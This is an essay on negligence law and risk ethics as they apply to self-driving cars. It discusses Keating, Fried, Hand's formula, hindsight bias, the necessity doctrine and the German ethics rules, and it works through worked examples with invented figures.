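In *Is Cost-Benefit Analysis the Only Game in Town?*, the tort theorist Gregory Keating (2018) replies to Fried by pointing out that American law already contains stricter standards than cost-benefit analysis. Cost-benefit analysis requires precautions until the next one would cost more than the harm it prevents. A feasibility standard, which Keating finds in clean-air and workplace law, requires an industry to reduce significant risks as far as it can without endangering its long-term survival. The law on pesticide residues in food goes further and requires "reasonable certainty" of no harm, whatever the cost.

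Cost-benefit analysis and a feasibility standard can lead to different decisions about reversing cameras, which Keating mentions. To use invented figures, suppose cameras would save 100 lives a year and the regulator values a life at $5 million, for a yearly benefit of $500 million. If the cameras cost $600 million a year, they fail a cost-benefit test. A feasibility standard would require them if the risk were significant and carmakers could afford them.

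He gives two reasons for sometimes going beyond cost-benefit analysis. First, the people who gain from a risk are often not the people it injures, so society is unlike a single patient who accepts a painful operation to be healthier later. Second, serious injury is worse than an ordinary cost because it removes abilities that people need whatever they want to do with their lives, and few benefits add as much as such an injury takes away.

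Keating's *Negligent Wrongs* applies these ideas to the meaning of reasonable care. People act rationally when they pursue their own interests intelligently, but they act reasonably when they can justify their conduct to those it affects. Drivers owe this justification to the children who cross at traffic lights, even though they don't know which children will cross. This is a strong answer to Fried's worry about unidentified victims, because one group of people can owe a duty to another even when nobody can name the person a breach would hurt.

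Keating's account is less definite about how much care is fair. *Reasonableness and Risk* (Keating 2025) uses the example of a speed limit. All drivers may impose the same risks on one another at a limit of 55 miles per hour, but the same would be true at 100, so fairness between drivers cannot determine the limit. Keating adds that the risks must be worth running, which depends on why people travel and how urgent their reasons are. Judging this means comparing gains with losses, and Fried could fairly say that it reintroduces weighing. Keating would still give injuries more weight than an economist would, but the example does not show how much more. Pedestrians are a further difficulty because they cannot impose an equal risk in return, since even a child on foot poses almost no danger to the people in a car.

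This dispute is about how much precaution to take, and it has little bearing on when to judge that precaution. Economists, ex ante contractualists and Keating can all assess a speed limit by the risks that people could foresee when they set it. The main opponents are contractualists who let people object based on what eventually happens to them, and on their view it is hard to justify letting anyone drive at all.

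### Two drivers and one lapse

Keating quotes a story by the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron about two drivers named Fate and Fortune. Both are driving through a shopping district at or near the speed limit when they glance at bargains in a shop window. Fortune looks back at the road and finishes the journey without incident. Fate fails to notice that the traffic has slowed and hits a motorcyclist, who spends the rest of his life in a wheelchair. Unlike Nagel's truck driver, who had neglected his brakes, Fate has only done what nearly every driver does at some time.

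If the outcome determined whether the glance was wrong, neither driver could know while glancing whether they were doing wrong. Both had the same reason to keep looking at the road. Fried argues that a theory that judges choices only once their results are known cannot guide how people act, and she treats regret at a bad result as an emotional response that need not change how we judge the choice. Even if Nagel is right that results affect blame, a driving instructor would still teach Fate and Fortune the same thing.

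Negligence law nevertheless makes only Fate pay. Fried explains this by separating the question of what conduct to allow from that of who should bear a loss. Damages compensate for a loss, and Fortune has not caused one. People can sometimes ask a court to stop a dangerous activity, but they seldom learn of the danger in time. She therefore thinks the requirement of harm comes from the remedy that claimants seek and is little guide to when conduct becomes wrong. Public authorities can act earlier, for instance by punishing drunk drivers who have hit nobody or by refusing to approve a drug.

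John Goldberg and Benjamin Zipursky, two tort scholars whom Fried criticises, also argue that requiring an injury before someone can sue protects liberty, because people would have much less freedom to go about their lives if every careless moment could lead to a lawsuit. The requirement is a reasonable limit on private lawsuits, but it would be a poor rule for safety. As Fried says, nobody would wait for scaffolding to collapse before deciding whether the builders had put it up safely.

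Keating gives physical harm more importance in its own right. He cites courts that rejected asbestos claims from people who had cell damage but could still breathe normally. These claimants had real worries and medical bills, but in Keating's view, negligence law requires more than that because it protects people's ability to act. His explanation and Fried's can both be true, since an injury doesn't turn careful conduct into careless conduct under either one.

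None of this removes the unfairness in Waldron's story, where two drivers are each inattentive for a moment but only one becomes responsible for a ruined life. Insurance can spread the financial cost, but not the guilt. This kind of luck matters less for a company with a large fleet. If its software repeatedly fails to notice slowing traffic for a second, and one such lapse in 100,000 causes a collision, then 10 million lapses will cause about 100 collisions. The company is responsible for both the harmless lapses and the harmful ones, so its collisions are evidence of the risk it was taking.

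### Who bears the remaining risk

Judging precautions ex ante still raises the question of who should be harmed. Goodall gives the example of a self-driving car travelling between a truck and a small car. It can make itself safer by moving away from the truck, but this brings it nearer the small car. *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles* (Krügel and Uhl, 2024) reports that a 2014 Google patent describes this manoeuvre and the option of leaving more room for vulnerable road users. Davnall's advice to brake in a straight line is for emergencies, and none has arisen here, so it does not settle where in the lane the car should be.

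Invented figures show what the manoeuvre can do. Suppose a collision with the truck kills the self-driving car's passenger half the time and does not hurt the truck driver. A collision with the small car kills the passenger 10% of the time and the small car's driver 30% of the time. Over some very large distance, a fleet might have these results:

| Position in lane | Truck collisions | Small-car collisions | Passengers killed | Small-car drivers killed | Total killed |
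|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre | 10 | 10 | 6 | 3 | 9 |
| Nearer the small car | 6 | 15 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 9 |

Both positions have the same expected number of deaths, so a company that counted only deaths would have no reason to prefer either. But the second shifts some of the danger from the company's customers to other people. Keating's question about fair terms applies even though no death is certain, and a company that advertised the manoeuvre to its customers as a safety feature would be leaving out the added danger to others.

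In December 2021, Krügel and Uhl put a similar choice to 1,807 people in an online survey. The sample was representative of the German population aged 18 to 69 by age, gender and federal state. Each person saw one of 29 traffic situations in which a self-driving car was between two other road users, and chose the car's position with a 99-step slider. The instructions said that a collision was very unlikely but would kill everyone involved, and that moving closer to either road user made hitting them more likely. The middle position gave the lowest overall chance of a collision.

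On average, people left the self-driving car in the middle when each neighbouring car held one person, but otherwise moved it towards the car with fewer people. If they had cared only about avoiding collisions, they would have left it in the middle in every case. In the fitted trend, respondents placed an empty self-driving car about nine steps further from a neighbouring car with five people than from one with a single person. For respondents who imagined themselves inside, the shift was about six steps, which was not significantly different statistically. Respondents gave a cyclist slightly more room than a car with one occupant, but that difference could be due to chance.

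The respondents were therefore willing to accept some extra risk to themselves to protect a larger group. In the surveys by Bonnefon and colleagues, by contrast, people preferred to buy cars that protected their passengers. Krügel and Uhl suggest that people may be more generous when they face a risk than when they face certain death. They also checked whether respondents had understood the extra risk to themselves. In a follow-up survey, 99 of 108 people correctly said that the middle position was safest for the car.

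Other experiments also suggest that the size of the risk affects people's choices. In *Risk of Injury in Moral Dilemmas With Autonomous Vehicles*, participants were more willing to put the driver at risk to save pedestrians when the danger to the driver was low and the danger to the pedestrians was high. Neither study shows what people would do with their own lives at stake. Moving a slider had no consequences for participants, and Krügel and Uhl propose repeating their survey with money that participants would lose in a collision. Their sample may also have been unusually attentive. In the 2022 preprint of their study, more than half of the 4,104 participants failed at least one of two comprehension questions.

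Krügel and Uhl suggest that a company could base its distribution of risk on public agreement by training its driving software on the judgements of a representative sample. But an average slider position is a weak form of agreement. Someone who sometimes drives alone and sometimes with a full car would gain from the public's preferred rule on some trips and lose on others. A commuter who always drives alone would never get the wider margin, and could object to the rule on grounds that ex ante contractualists recognise.

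## What reasonable care requires

The argument for judging autonomous systems by precaution depends on negligence law having a workable method for assessing risk. Courts reach a verdict in roughly four steps. They identify a precaution the defendant did not take, ask whether a careful person would have foreseen the harm, weigh the burden of the precaution against the risk, and ask whether the precaution would have prevented the injury.

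Simons's *Negligence* includes the untaken precaution in the definition of negligence, so a complaint that a car "should have been safer" gives a court no precaution to weigh. In the tunnel scene, the child's family would have to name a specific one. They might argue that the car should have slowed to 30 km/h before the rock, or kept further away from it, or that the company should not have sent its cars down that road. Each precaution would have imposed a different burden and prevented a different set of injuries.

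### The barge with nobody on board

Judge Learned Hand set out his formula in the Second Circuit's *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), a federal appeal about a sunken barge. In January 1944, men from a tug in New York harbour adjusted the lines holding a row of six barges to a pier, and the barges broke loose soon afterwards. One, the *Anna C*, drifted against a tanker. The tanker's propeller made a hole in the hull of the barge, which sank with its cargo of flour. The barge's attendant, or bargee, had gone ashore 21 hours earlier and later made up a story to explain his absence. The barge's owner wanted compensation, and the companies responsible for the tug argued that the owner was partly to blame.

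The precaution the owner failed to take was keeping a bargee on board during working hours. The harm was foreseeable because tugs were constantly moving barges in and out, the January days were short, and the harbour was busy with wartime traffic. The owner could expect that somebody in a hurry would do the work badly. In Hand's formula, P was the probability that the barge would break away, L the gravity of the resulting injury and B the burden of adequate precautions. Hand put no numbers into it, but he observed that the danger is greater in a storm or a crowded harbour, and that the burden is real because the bargee has to go ashore sometimes. The court required a bargee on board only during daylight working hours, unless he had an excuse for being away.

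The last step was to divide the damages. A bargee could not have stopped the barges from breaking loose, since the tug's men would have ignored his protests, so the owner recovered in full for the hole. But a bargee would have found the leak and called two nearby tugs, which had pumps and could have kept the barge afloat. The owner therefore bore a third of the loss from the sinking.

The same division could apply in the tunnel scene if the child appears only 5 metres ahead, too close for even a car at 30 km/h to avoid a collision. On the figures used earlier, that car hits the child at about 27 km/h, while a car at 50 km/h hits the child before it begins to brake. A court that followed Hand's reasoning could make the company pay for the injuries that the lower speed would have avoided.

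Foreseeability limits what people have to guard against. In *Blyth v Birmingham Waterworks*, the source of the classic definition of negligence, a plug on a water main had worked for 25 years when an exceptionally severe frost made it leak into a house. The judges found no negligence because the company had prepared for the frosts that experience would lead people to expect. Children run into roads far more often than such frosts occur, so a car company could hardly call a child in the road unforeseeable, even if its own software had never encountered one.

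### Custom and technical standards

Hand left open whether a bargee had to be on board at night, and thought the custom of the harbour might settle it. He had been less deferential to custom fifteen years earlier in *The T.J. Hooper*. *An Initial Assessment of Standards in Technology Tort Litigation* (Hurwitz and Lu, 2026) treats that case as the starting point for the subject. Some tugs carried radio receivers at the time, but this was not the general custom. The tugs in the case had none, and their crews missed warnings of an approaching storm. Hand held the owners negligent, because a whole industry "may have unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices".

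If no company's cars slowed down beside parked vans that might hide a pedestrian, that would not excuse any of them, provided that a practical way of doing it existed. *Generating Efficient Behaviour with Predictive Visibility Risk for Scenarios with Occlusions*, by Wang, Fernandez Lopez and Stiller, describes a planner that estimates the risk of hitting something out of view and includes it among the quantities the car tries to minimise. Gilhuly, Sadeghi and colleagues (2022) warn in *Looking for Trouble* that methods which treat every hidden area as unsafe make cars overly cautious, especially when nothing is there. A claimant could use the first paper to show that the precaution was possible, and a company could use the second to show its drawbacks. Neither would prove that the method was ready for production cars. In *The T.J. Hooper*, other tugs already carried radios, which is stronger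 evidence that a precaution is practical than a published paper.

Hurwitz and Lu surveyed reported American cases involving technology and found that complying with a technical standard almost never settles a case, and that failing to comply is rarely enough to lose one. Their sample was fairly small, and they used ChatGPT for research and drafting, but the finding fits the older case law they cite. Courts usually treat a standard as evidence on a narrower point, such as whether a precaution was feasible or whether engineers knew of a danger by a certain date. It can also give an expert witness firmer support than personal opinion. Courts ask whether the standard addresses the risk in dispute and whether it existed at the time, since one published after a crash is weak evidence of what the company should have known before it.

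Safety legislation carries more weight. Under the doctrine of negligence per se, breaking a safety law can itself establish the breach if the law was meant to protect that kind of person from that kind of harm. The usual example is driving at night without the headlights that a statute requires, and speeding near the tunnel may also qualify. A New York court refused to extend the doctrine to an unlicensed doctor because lacking a licence does not show that the treatment was careless. Obeying the law is normally only a minimum, so keeping to the speed limit would not prove that the car was driven with reasonable care. The main exception is pre-emption, where federal law displaces claims under state law, though Hurwitz and Lu find courts reluctant to infer that Congress intended this.

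Standards for AI may be even weaker evidence. Industry custom is persuasive largely because it reflects lessons from past accidents, and organisations are writing AI standards before many accidents have happened. Hurwitz and Lu therefore expect courts to consult these standards without treating them as a safe harbour, though a legislature could expressly grant that protection.

### What twelve seconds are worth

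Courts rarely have figures for any of the Hand formula's three terms, so it is less precise than it looks. But transport officials do put prices on time and lives, which makes a worked example possible. Suppose a driverless car slows from 25 to 15 mph for 200 metres as it passes a row of parked vans. The stretch takes about 18 seconds at the higher speed and 30 at the lower, so the precaution adds about 12 seconds, ignoring the time spent braking and accelerating.

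The US Department of Transportation's *Preparing a Benefit-Cost Analysis* (2026) values travel time at $21.80 per person per hour and the prevention of one death at $13.7 million, both in 2024 prices. For a single passenger, the burden is

B = (12 ÷ 3,600) × $21.80 ≈ $0.073.

Slowing down is then justified if it reduces the chance of a death by more than

$0.073 ÷ $13,700,000 ≈ 1 in 190 million.

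With the department's average of 1.52 people per car, the burden rises to 11 cents and the threshold to about 1 in 125 million.

The probabilities that justify slowing down are very small, but the car should still slow down only where the danger is several times greater than average. Americans suffer roughly 1.2 road deaths per 100 million miles driven, which is about one death per 670 million trips over a 200-metre stretch. Even if slowing down removed that risk entirely, it would not be worth a 12-second delay on an average stretch of road. The car therefore has to be able to recognise the more dangerous places.

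Whether slowing down is justified can depend on the street, as some invented figures show. Suppose that once in every million passes along one street, a pedestrian steps out too close for the car to stop, and that the car would kill 5% of these pedestrians at 25 mph but 1% at 15 mph. Slowing down reduces the chance of a death by 4% of one in a million, or 1 in 25 million, which is more than seven times the threshold for a single passenger. On a quieter street where someone steps out once in 10 million passes, the reduction is 1 in 250 million, which is below the threshold. Counting injuries as well as deaths would make slowing down easier to justify on both streets.

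The dollar value assigned to a life is uncertain. The US Department of Transportation's *Revised Departmental Guidance 2013* (2013) set a central value of $9.1 million and required analysts to test their results at $5.2 million and $12.9 million as well. The same proportions today would put the threshold for one passenger between about 1 in 110 million and 1 in 270 million, and at the upper dollar value the car should slow down on the quieter street too. Officials have also disagreed about whether to value children's lives more highly. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission had adopted a value for children twice as high as for adults but has now abandoned it (Federal Register, 2026). Doubling the value would move the threshold for a child's death to about 1 in 380 million.

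No court has to use any of these prices, and they matter less than the chance that somebody will step into the road. The highest official value of a life is about 2.5 times the lowest, whereas the chance of meeting a pedestrian could easily be a hundred times higher at a school entrance than on an empty industrial road. A company that wanted to defend its driving policy would therefore do better to measure how likely pedestrians are on each road than to argue about the value of a life.

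### Weights in a Google patent

Teller and Lombrozo (2015), in *Consideration of risks in active sensing for an autonomous vehicle*, patented a way for the car to do this kind of sum itself. Goodall describes their example, in which a car has stopped behind a large truck that blocks its view of a traffic light. Moving into the left lane would let it see the light, but would also expose it to several risks. The method multiplies a weight for each bad event by its probability to get a penalty:

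| Bad event | Weight | Probability | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large truck hits the car | 5,000 | 0.01% | 0.5 |
| Oncoming vehicle hits the car | 20,000 | 0.01% | 2 |
| Vehicle in the left lane hits the car from behind | 10,000 | 0.03% | 3 |
| Car hits a pedestrian who runs into the road | 100,000 | 0.001% | 1 |
| Car loses information from its camera | 10 | 10% | 1 |
| Car loses information from another sensor | 2 | 25% | 0.5 |
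| Move interferes with a planned right turn | 50 | 100% or 0% | 50 or 0 |

The penalties total 8 if the car is going straight on and 58 if it plans to turn right. Teller and Lombrozo's method compares the total with a threshold that depends on the expected gain in useful information. If the total is lower, the car moves. Otherwise it repeats the calculation for a modified move, such as a smaller change of position. With an invented threshold of 20, the car would move left if it were going straight on, and would look for a smaller move or stay put if it planned to turn right.

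The possible injuries have little effect on this decision. The planned turn contributes 50, while all four collisions together contribute 6.5. The risk of hitting a pedestrian counts for no more than the risk of losing information from the camera. If a programmer made the pedestrian twelve times as important, the total would rise only to 19, still below the threshold of 20, and the car would still move left.

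Official values give a very different answer. If the collision were certain to kill the pedestrian, a 0.001% chance of it would count as a loss of $137, or more than six hours of one person's time. Even if only one in ten such collisions were fatal, the loss would be about 38 minutes. A car waiting at an ordinary red light would gain far less than that by moving, so on these figures it should stay where it is unless the truck has broken down. Goodall stresses that the weights are only examples, and the table is not evidence of how any real car drives. But it shows that a company can weigh risks explicitly and still be careless, if it chooses poor weights or sets the threshold too high. A court could examine those choices as it would any other untaken precaution.

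Goodall still prefers this approach to ranking harms in a fixed order. A car that ranked avoiding other vehicles above almost everything else might accelerate for a 1% chance of missing one, even if it could brake and have only a mild collision. He cautions that officials intend the price of a life for small risks spread over many people. Paying $13.7 million does not entitle anyone to kill a particular person. He suggests that the weight given to a death should rise steeply as the death becomes more likely, which would make the calculation less like ordinary cost-benefit analysis.

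### Care that is more than arithmetic

American juries seldom hear the Hand formula. Judges usually ask them to decide what a reasonably careful person would have done in the circumstances, and let them weigh the considerations themselves. Defenders of the formula can reply that such a person would consider the same three factors: the probability of harm, its severity, and the burden of preventing it. Hand himself offered the algebra only as a possible aid to seeing these clearly. The reply is fair if the formula is meant to list what matters, but less convincing if it is meant to predict verdicts. A company that showed a jury its calculation could not count on the jury to accept it.

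The story of the Ford Pinto is the best-known warning. In the popular version, which Simons retells, Ford found that strengthening the fuel tanks of 12.5 million vehicles would cost $11 each, or $137.5 million, and would prevent 180 deaths, 180 serious burns and 2,100 vehicle fires. Ford valued that benefit at $49.5 million, so it did nothing. Simons calls the story mythical. Ford did not base its decision on these figures, which covered all American cars and concerned rollovers, and the value of $200,000 per death came from a government agency. Much of what seems callous in the story comes from that low value. The precaution would have been worth its cost at any value above about $690,000 per death in 1973 money, or roughly $5 million today, and the Department of Transportation now uses more than twice that.

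Simons has a deeper objection to pure cost-benefit analysis, one that changing the values assigned to costs and benefits would not remove. He imagines two speeding drivers. Amy is taking her child to hospital and reasonably believes it is an emergency. Beatrice is going to a business meeting and reasonably believes that missing it would delay a new health-care system and might cost several lives. Amy seems justified in speeding but Beatrice does not, even though Beatrice's trip may do more good. Simons concludes that reasonable care involves weighing, but that the weights depend on more than the size of the benefits, a view he calls pluralistic balancing.

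An economist could answer that Beatrice's benefits are remote, and that other drivers would abuse a rule that let people speed whenever they expected some distant good. This explains part of the difference between the two drivers. But giving a car one price for time is still a problem, because the car would value twelve seconds at $0.07 whether the passenger is going to work or having a heart attack, unless a programmer decides that some reasons for hurrying count for more. On Simons's view, somebody has to make that decision, and it is a moral one.

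Another complaint is that "reasonable" is too vague for engineers to use. *Mind the Gaps* reports an attempt to turn the British Highway Code's rules on junctions into computer logic. An instruction to stop behind the line at a stop sign is easy to express, but advice to "take extra care" is much harder and may need additional rules to supply the common sense that human readers already have. However, a vague standard can fit different circumstances. Before stating his formula, Hand reviewed more than a dozen earlier cases about unattended vessels, which had gone both ways, and concluded that no general rule was possible because the danger varied with the place and the time. Similarly, a fixed speed for passing parked vans would be too slow on some streets and too fast on others. The drawback of this flexibility is that companies may learn whether their judgement was acceptable only after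 somebody has been hurt.

### Knowing how it turned out

Simons compares ex ante judgement to stopping a videotape at the moment of choice and asking what the person should do next. But jurors already know what happened. He cites research on hindsight bias showing that people, including professionals such as doctors, estimate the original risk as much higher when they know it led to harm.

Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski tested the effect of hindsight bias on negligence verdicts in 1995, using a case about a city and a riverside property that might flood. One group took part in a mock administrative hearing before any flood and decided whether the city should take an extra precaution. Another group saw parallel evidence as a trial after a flood and decided whether the city had been negligent not to take the precaution. Three quarters of the first group thought a flood too unlikely to justify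 the precaution, but 57% of the second group found the city negligent for going without it. Participants who knew about the flood also gave higher estimates of its probability. A third group received a warning meant to counteract the bias, but its verdicts were not significantly different from those of the second group.

This is a serious problem for the claim that negligence law works well, because the bias affects P, which mattered most in the parked-van example. Some revision of the estimate of P after an accident is reasonable. If a company estimated that its cars would hit a pedestrian once in 100 million miles and they hit three in the first million, the estimate was almost certainly wrong. A single flood or collision is much weaker evidence, since accidents sometimes happen even when the risk was estimated correctly.

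Simons points out that the only complete way to stop an injury from biasing jurors is to keep them from learning about it, which is hardly possible in a trial about that injury. Safety assessors have more freedom because self-driving cars record what their sensors detect. An assessor could stop the recording a few seconds before a collision and ask reviewers how fast the car should be going. If the reviewers also watched similar recordings in which nothing happened, they could not tell which ones ended in an injury. Risk estimates that a company wrote down before releasing its cars would also help, although a company that expects a lawsuit has a reason to understate them.

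### Computing foreseeability

Some researchers hope to make these judgements by computer. According to *Towards Computational Foreseeability* (Kraus, Boggess and colleagues, 2025), manufacturers currently simulate a type of event, set limits on variables such as speed, and count only what falls within those limits as foreseeable. This can miss rare but obvious dangers. If the simulations never included a child chasing a ball into a quiet street, the method would treat that event as unforeseeable, though any driver would know it could happen.

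Kraus and colleagues propose using the Hand formula instead. Experts would first build a library of scenarios showing how a reasonable self-driving car behaves. The burden is the difference in time, comfort and safety costs between the real car's best plan and the reasonable car's plan. The method then estimates the probability of each injury and multiplies it by the US National Safety Council's average cost for that injury, which is $1,869,000 for a fatal one.

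They illustrate the method with two versions of the same accident. In a quiet neighbourhood, the burden of stopping abruptly is 28,000, less than the expected loss of 1,162,965, so they classify the accident as foreseeable and the car's behaviour as unacceptable. On a busy highway, stopping abruptly could cause the vehicle behind to hit the car and kill its passengers. The burden there is 1,878,000, more than the expected loss of 868,190, so they classify the accident as unforeseeable and excuse the car.

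The highway result depends on setting the burden at slightly more than the cost of a fatal injury, which amounts to treating a passenger's death as almost certain if the car brakes hard. If the expected harm from braking were less than half as large, the verdict would reverse. The label "unforeseeable" is also misleading. Hand used the comparison to decide which precautions people owe against a danger they can foresee, and a danger does not become harder to foresee because it is burdensome to avoid. On the highway, the car detects the ball before the accident, so it is more accurate to say that a child was foreseeable but hard braking was not a reasonable response.

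The choice of starting point causes more difficulty. Kraus and colleagues calculate the probabilities three seconds before the accident in the neighbourhood and two seconds before it on the highway, and acknowledge that choosing this moment is an unsolved problem. In the neighbourhood, the chance of a fatal injury at that point is already 60%. The figure is this high only because they began with an accident and worked backwards, which builds hindsight into the calculation. Starting so late also leaves out the most obvious precaution, not speeding, since the car was already speeding before the ball appeared. Starting when the car turned into the street would bring its speed into the comparison, but the chance of a death would then be tiny, and estimating it would require data from a great many journeys on which no child appeared.

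## When a collision can no longer be avoided

Some collisions are unavoidable however carefully a car drives, as when a tree falls, another driver runs a red light, or a cyclist swerves into its path at the last moment. The precaution standard still applies to what the car does next, because somebody chose that response in advance and could have chosen it well or badly.

Suppose a self-driving car is travelling at 80 km/h on a country road. A cyclist 20 metres ahead, riding in the same direction at 20 km/h, moves in front of it without looking. With the reaction time and grip used earlier, a car that brakes in its lane hits the bicycle at a relative speed of about 39 km/h. If the car uses all its grip to steer, it has just enough room to move a metre and a half sideways and miss the bicycle, but this puts it in the path of an oncoming car while it is still travelling at almost 80 km/h.

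### Emergencies and who made them

Under the sudden emergency doctrine in negligence law, a court compares the defendant with a reasonable person in the same emergency, who would have had no time to think. The usual teaching case is *Cordas v Peerless Transportation Co* (1941), from New York. An armed robber fleeing his victim got into a taxi and ordered the driver to go. The driver set off, braked suddenly and jumped out, and the empty taxi rolled onto the pavement and injured a mother and her two children. Jumping out of a moving taxi is normally careless, but the court dismissed the family's claim because the driver had acted in fear of his life.

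The doctrine does not cover emergencies that people create themselves. A speeding driver who brakes as well as anyone could when a child runs out may still be liable for the speeding. In the cyclist case, a court could find everything the car did in the last second reasonable and still ask whether 80 km/h was reasonable so close to a bicycle. At 60 km/h, the car would have needed only about 14 metres to slow to the cyclist's speed and would have avoided the collision.

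It is doubtful whether a car company could use the doctrine. Although the car has only half a second to respond, its designers had years, so Davnall argues that they lack the human driver's excuse. Kirchmair (2023), in *How to Regulate Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars*, draws a similar distinction in criminal law. In 1915 the German jurist Josef Kohler imagined a driver who cannot stop and can only choose whom to kill, and concluded that the courts certainly should not punish him. Kirchmair points out that this is a judgement about one person's guilt, made after the fact, and that a legislature cannot derive rules from it for how cars should behave.

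The company could reply that nobody had decided anything about this cyclist. Engineers mostly train driving systems instead of writing a rule for each situation, so in a sense the software computed its response on the spot. But the company chose the training and tests, and it could have simulated a cyclist moving out thousands of times before releasing the car. A court would still have to accept the limits of the car's sensors and brakes, as it would for any defendant. The special allowance in *Cordas* was for fear and haste, and neither affected the people who designed the response.

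### What necessity allows

The defence of necessity suits a programmed response better, because it covers deliberate choices of a lesser harm. In *Vincent v Lake Erie Transportation Co* (1910), a steamship's crew kept it tied to a dock in Duluth during a violent storm, replacing the ropes as they gave way. The waves threw the ship against the dock and did $500 of damage. The Minnesota Supreme Court thought the crew had acted prudently but made the shipowner pay, because the crew had saved the ship at the dock owner's expense. If a self-driving car went through a farmer's fence to avoid the cyclist, a court could likewise approve the manoeuvre and make the company pay for the fence.

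Courts are much less willing to accept killing one person to save others. In *R v Dudley and Stephens* (1884), two shipwrecked sailors had killed a dying cabin boy and eaten him to survive, and the English court rejected necessity as a defence to murder. Santoni de Sio's *Killing by Autonomous Vehicles and the Legal Doctrine of Necessity* considers which principles from the Anglo-American case law could guide the programming of cars. It begins by distinguishing justification from excuse. A justified act was right, while an excused act was wrong but the person is not to blame. The taxi driver's fear is most naturally an excuse. A company that had time to plan how its cars behave would need a justification.

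A legal defence is readily available when a car breaks only a traffic rule. *Exceptional Driving Principles for Autonomous Vehicles* (D'Amato, Dancel and colleagues, 2022) sets out Florida's jury instructions on necessity. The danger must be real and imminent, the defendant must have had no reasonable alternative, and the harm avoided must outweigh the harm caused. A car could therefore cross a double yellow line into an empty lane to avoid hitting a cyclist. Florida denies the defence to people who intentionally caused the danger. This is narrower than the exception to the emergency doctrine, which applies even to people who caused the danger through carelessness. D'Amato and colleagues add that a car should avoid hurting people even when its own mistake created the danger and its maker may have lost the defence.

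### Four answers to one cyclist

Chris Gerdes, an engineer at Stanford University, wrote those principles with collaborators at Ford. Their basic rule is that a car owes a duty of care to every road user and may not breach its duty to one to resolve a conflict with another. In *Designing Ethical Self-Driving Cars* (2023), an interview published by Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, Gerdes applies the rule to a bicycle that suddenly enters the car's lane. He says the car should do everything it physically can to avoid the cyclist, short of swerving into somebody who was obeying the law. He argues that people who follow the rules of the road are entitled to expect to travel safely, and that the outcome of a collision depends on too many unknowns for a car to calculate whose injuries would be worse.

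D'Amato and colleagues express the rule as distances. They draw a "duty of care envelope" around the car, which is the minimum gap that satisfies its duty to another road user, and a smaller envelope inside it that marks an imminent collision. A car may break traffic rules to escape a collision, but it must not bring anyone new inside the duty of care envelope. The size of that envelope can decide whether the car may swerve. Suppose going round the cyclist takes the car out of its lane for three seconds, and the oncoming car is also doing 80 km/h. The two cars close by about 133 metres in that time. If they start 100 metres apart, the car cannot get back in time, and at 300 metres it can do so easily. At 150 metres it would get back with 17 metres to spare, and whether this is enough depends on the envelope size that engineers have chosen. D'Amato and colleagues warn that an overly cautious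 envelope could rule out manoeuvres that would have saved somebody.

Lawlor (2021), in *The Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, reaches the same verdict on the cyclist by a different argument. He treats pavements, pedestrian crossings and traffic islands as safe spaces, and extends the idea to anyone who is where they are allowed to be. A car must not swerve if that would put a non-negligible risk on a person in a safe space, even to save several others. Because the oncoming driver is in her own lane, the car must brake and stay in its own. Lawlor defends this rule partly because it gives people some control over their own safety. They can protect themselves by staying where they ought to be, whereas reckless people could endanger careful ones if cars swerved to save the larger number.

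Kauppinen argues in *Who Should Bear the Risk When Self-Driving Vehicles Crash?* that who should bear the risk depends on who created the danger. If three students race each other over a wall and land in front of a truck, the driver should not save them by steering at a man on the footpath, because they chose to take the risk and he did not. The students don't deserve to be hit, but they have a weaker claim to be spared than he does. Likewise, if a cyclist moves out without looking, the risk should stay with the cyclist.

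Santoni de Sio offers constraints on the car's choice instead of a single rule. He finds little legal support for simply adding up lives, partly because the law does not treat them as amounts on a common scale, and he examines limits that come from obligations, responsibility, rights and authority. At least two of these limits count against the swerve here, because the cyclist is responsible for the conflict and the oncoming driver has a right not to have a car steered at her.

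The car should brake according to all four approaches. A program that simply minimised deaths would also brake, since the alternative is a head-on crash at a combined speed of about 160 km/h. The case therefore does little to show which approach is right, though their recommendations differ when the details change.

Lawlor adapts Nyholm and Smids's truck example to make the swerve much less dangerous. If the car stays in its lane, each of its five passengers has a 36% chance of dying, while swerving gives a pedestrian on the pavement a 1% chance. Lawlor still forbids the swerve, even though it would reduce the expected number of deaths from 1.8 to 0.01. He argues that, similarly, a surgeon may not perform a procedure on a healthy patient without consent to save five others, even if it has only a 1% chance of killing the patient. The comparison is less persuasive than it looks, because patients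 can refuse surgery and lose nothing, whereas most people are passengers on some days and pedestrians on others. A rule that allowed so many more deaths would probably leave them worse off overall. Lawlor does allow negligible risks, which he puts at far less than 1%, but he doesn't say where the limit is.

In a second version, a gust of wind blows the cyclist into the lane. Lawlor considers a similar case with pedestrians and does not change his answer, and the rule in D'Amato and colleagues also stays the same. Kauppinen's answer would change to minimising serious harm, because this cyclist made no reckless choice and has as strong a claim to be spared as the oncoming driver. The car would have to tell a careless cyclist from an unlucky one in a fraction of a second, which Kauppinen admits present cars cannot do. He takes this as a reason to consider keeping human drivers in charge where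 cars often meet pedestrians, although he expects that to lead to more accidents in total.

Finally, suppose there is a ditch where the oncoming lane was, so that swerving endangers only the self-driving car's passenger. Lawlor counts the car as a safe space for the people in it and would not sacrifice the passenger. If the cyclist is blameless, Kauppinen would put more of the risk on the passenger, because even a careful user bears some responsibility for choosing to travel by car, knowing that it can endanger others. Since this responsibility is slight, he suggests that the car might choose at random, with perhaps a four-fifths chance of endangering the passenger and a one-fifth chance of endangering the cyclist. This argument is stronger for someone who owns a car and uses it for pleasure than for someone who has no other way to reach a hospital, and Kauppinen makes an exception where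 not travelling would be an unreasonable burden.

For a car that cannot judge fault, braking in its own lane is the best available default. It needs no information about who is to blame, and other people can predict it. The case for this default is weakest when swerving would expose someone else to only a very small risk.

### What German law settles

Germany has gone further than most countries in writing such rules down. In 2017, a government Ethics Commission chaired by Udo Di Fabio, a former constitutual judge, published ethical rules for automated driving, which Kirchmair describes in detail. Under these rules, human life comes before animals and property, and cars must not distinguish between people by age, gender or physical condition. The commission also held that a genuine choice between one life and another can't be standardised in advance, because it depends on the situation.

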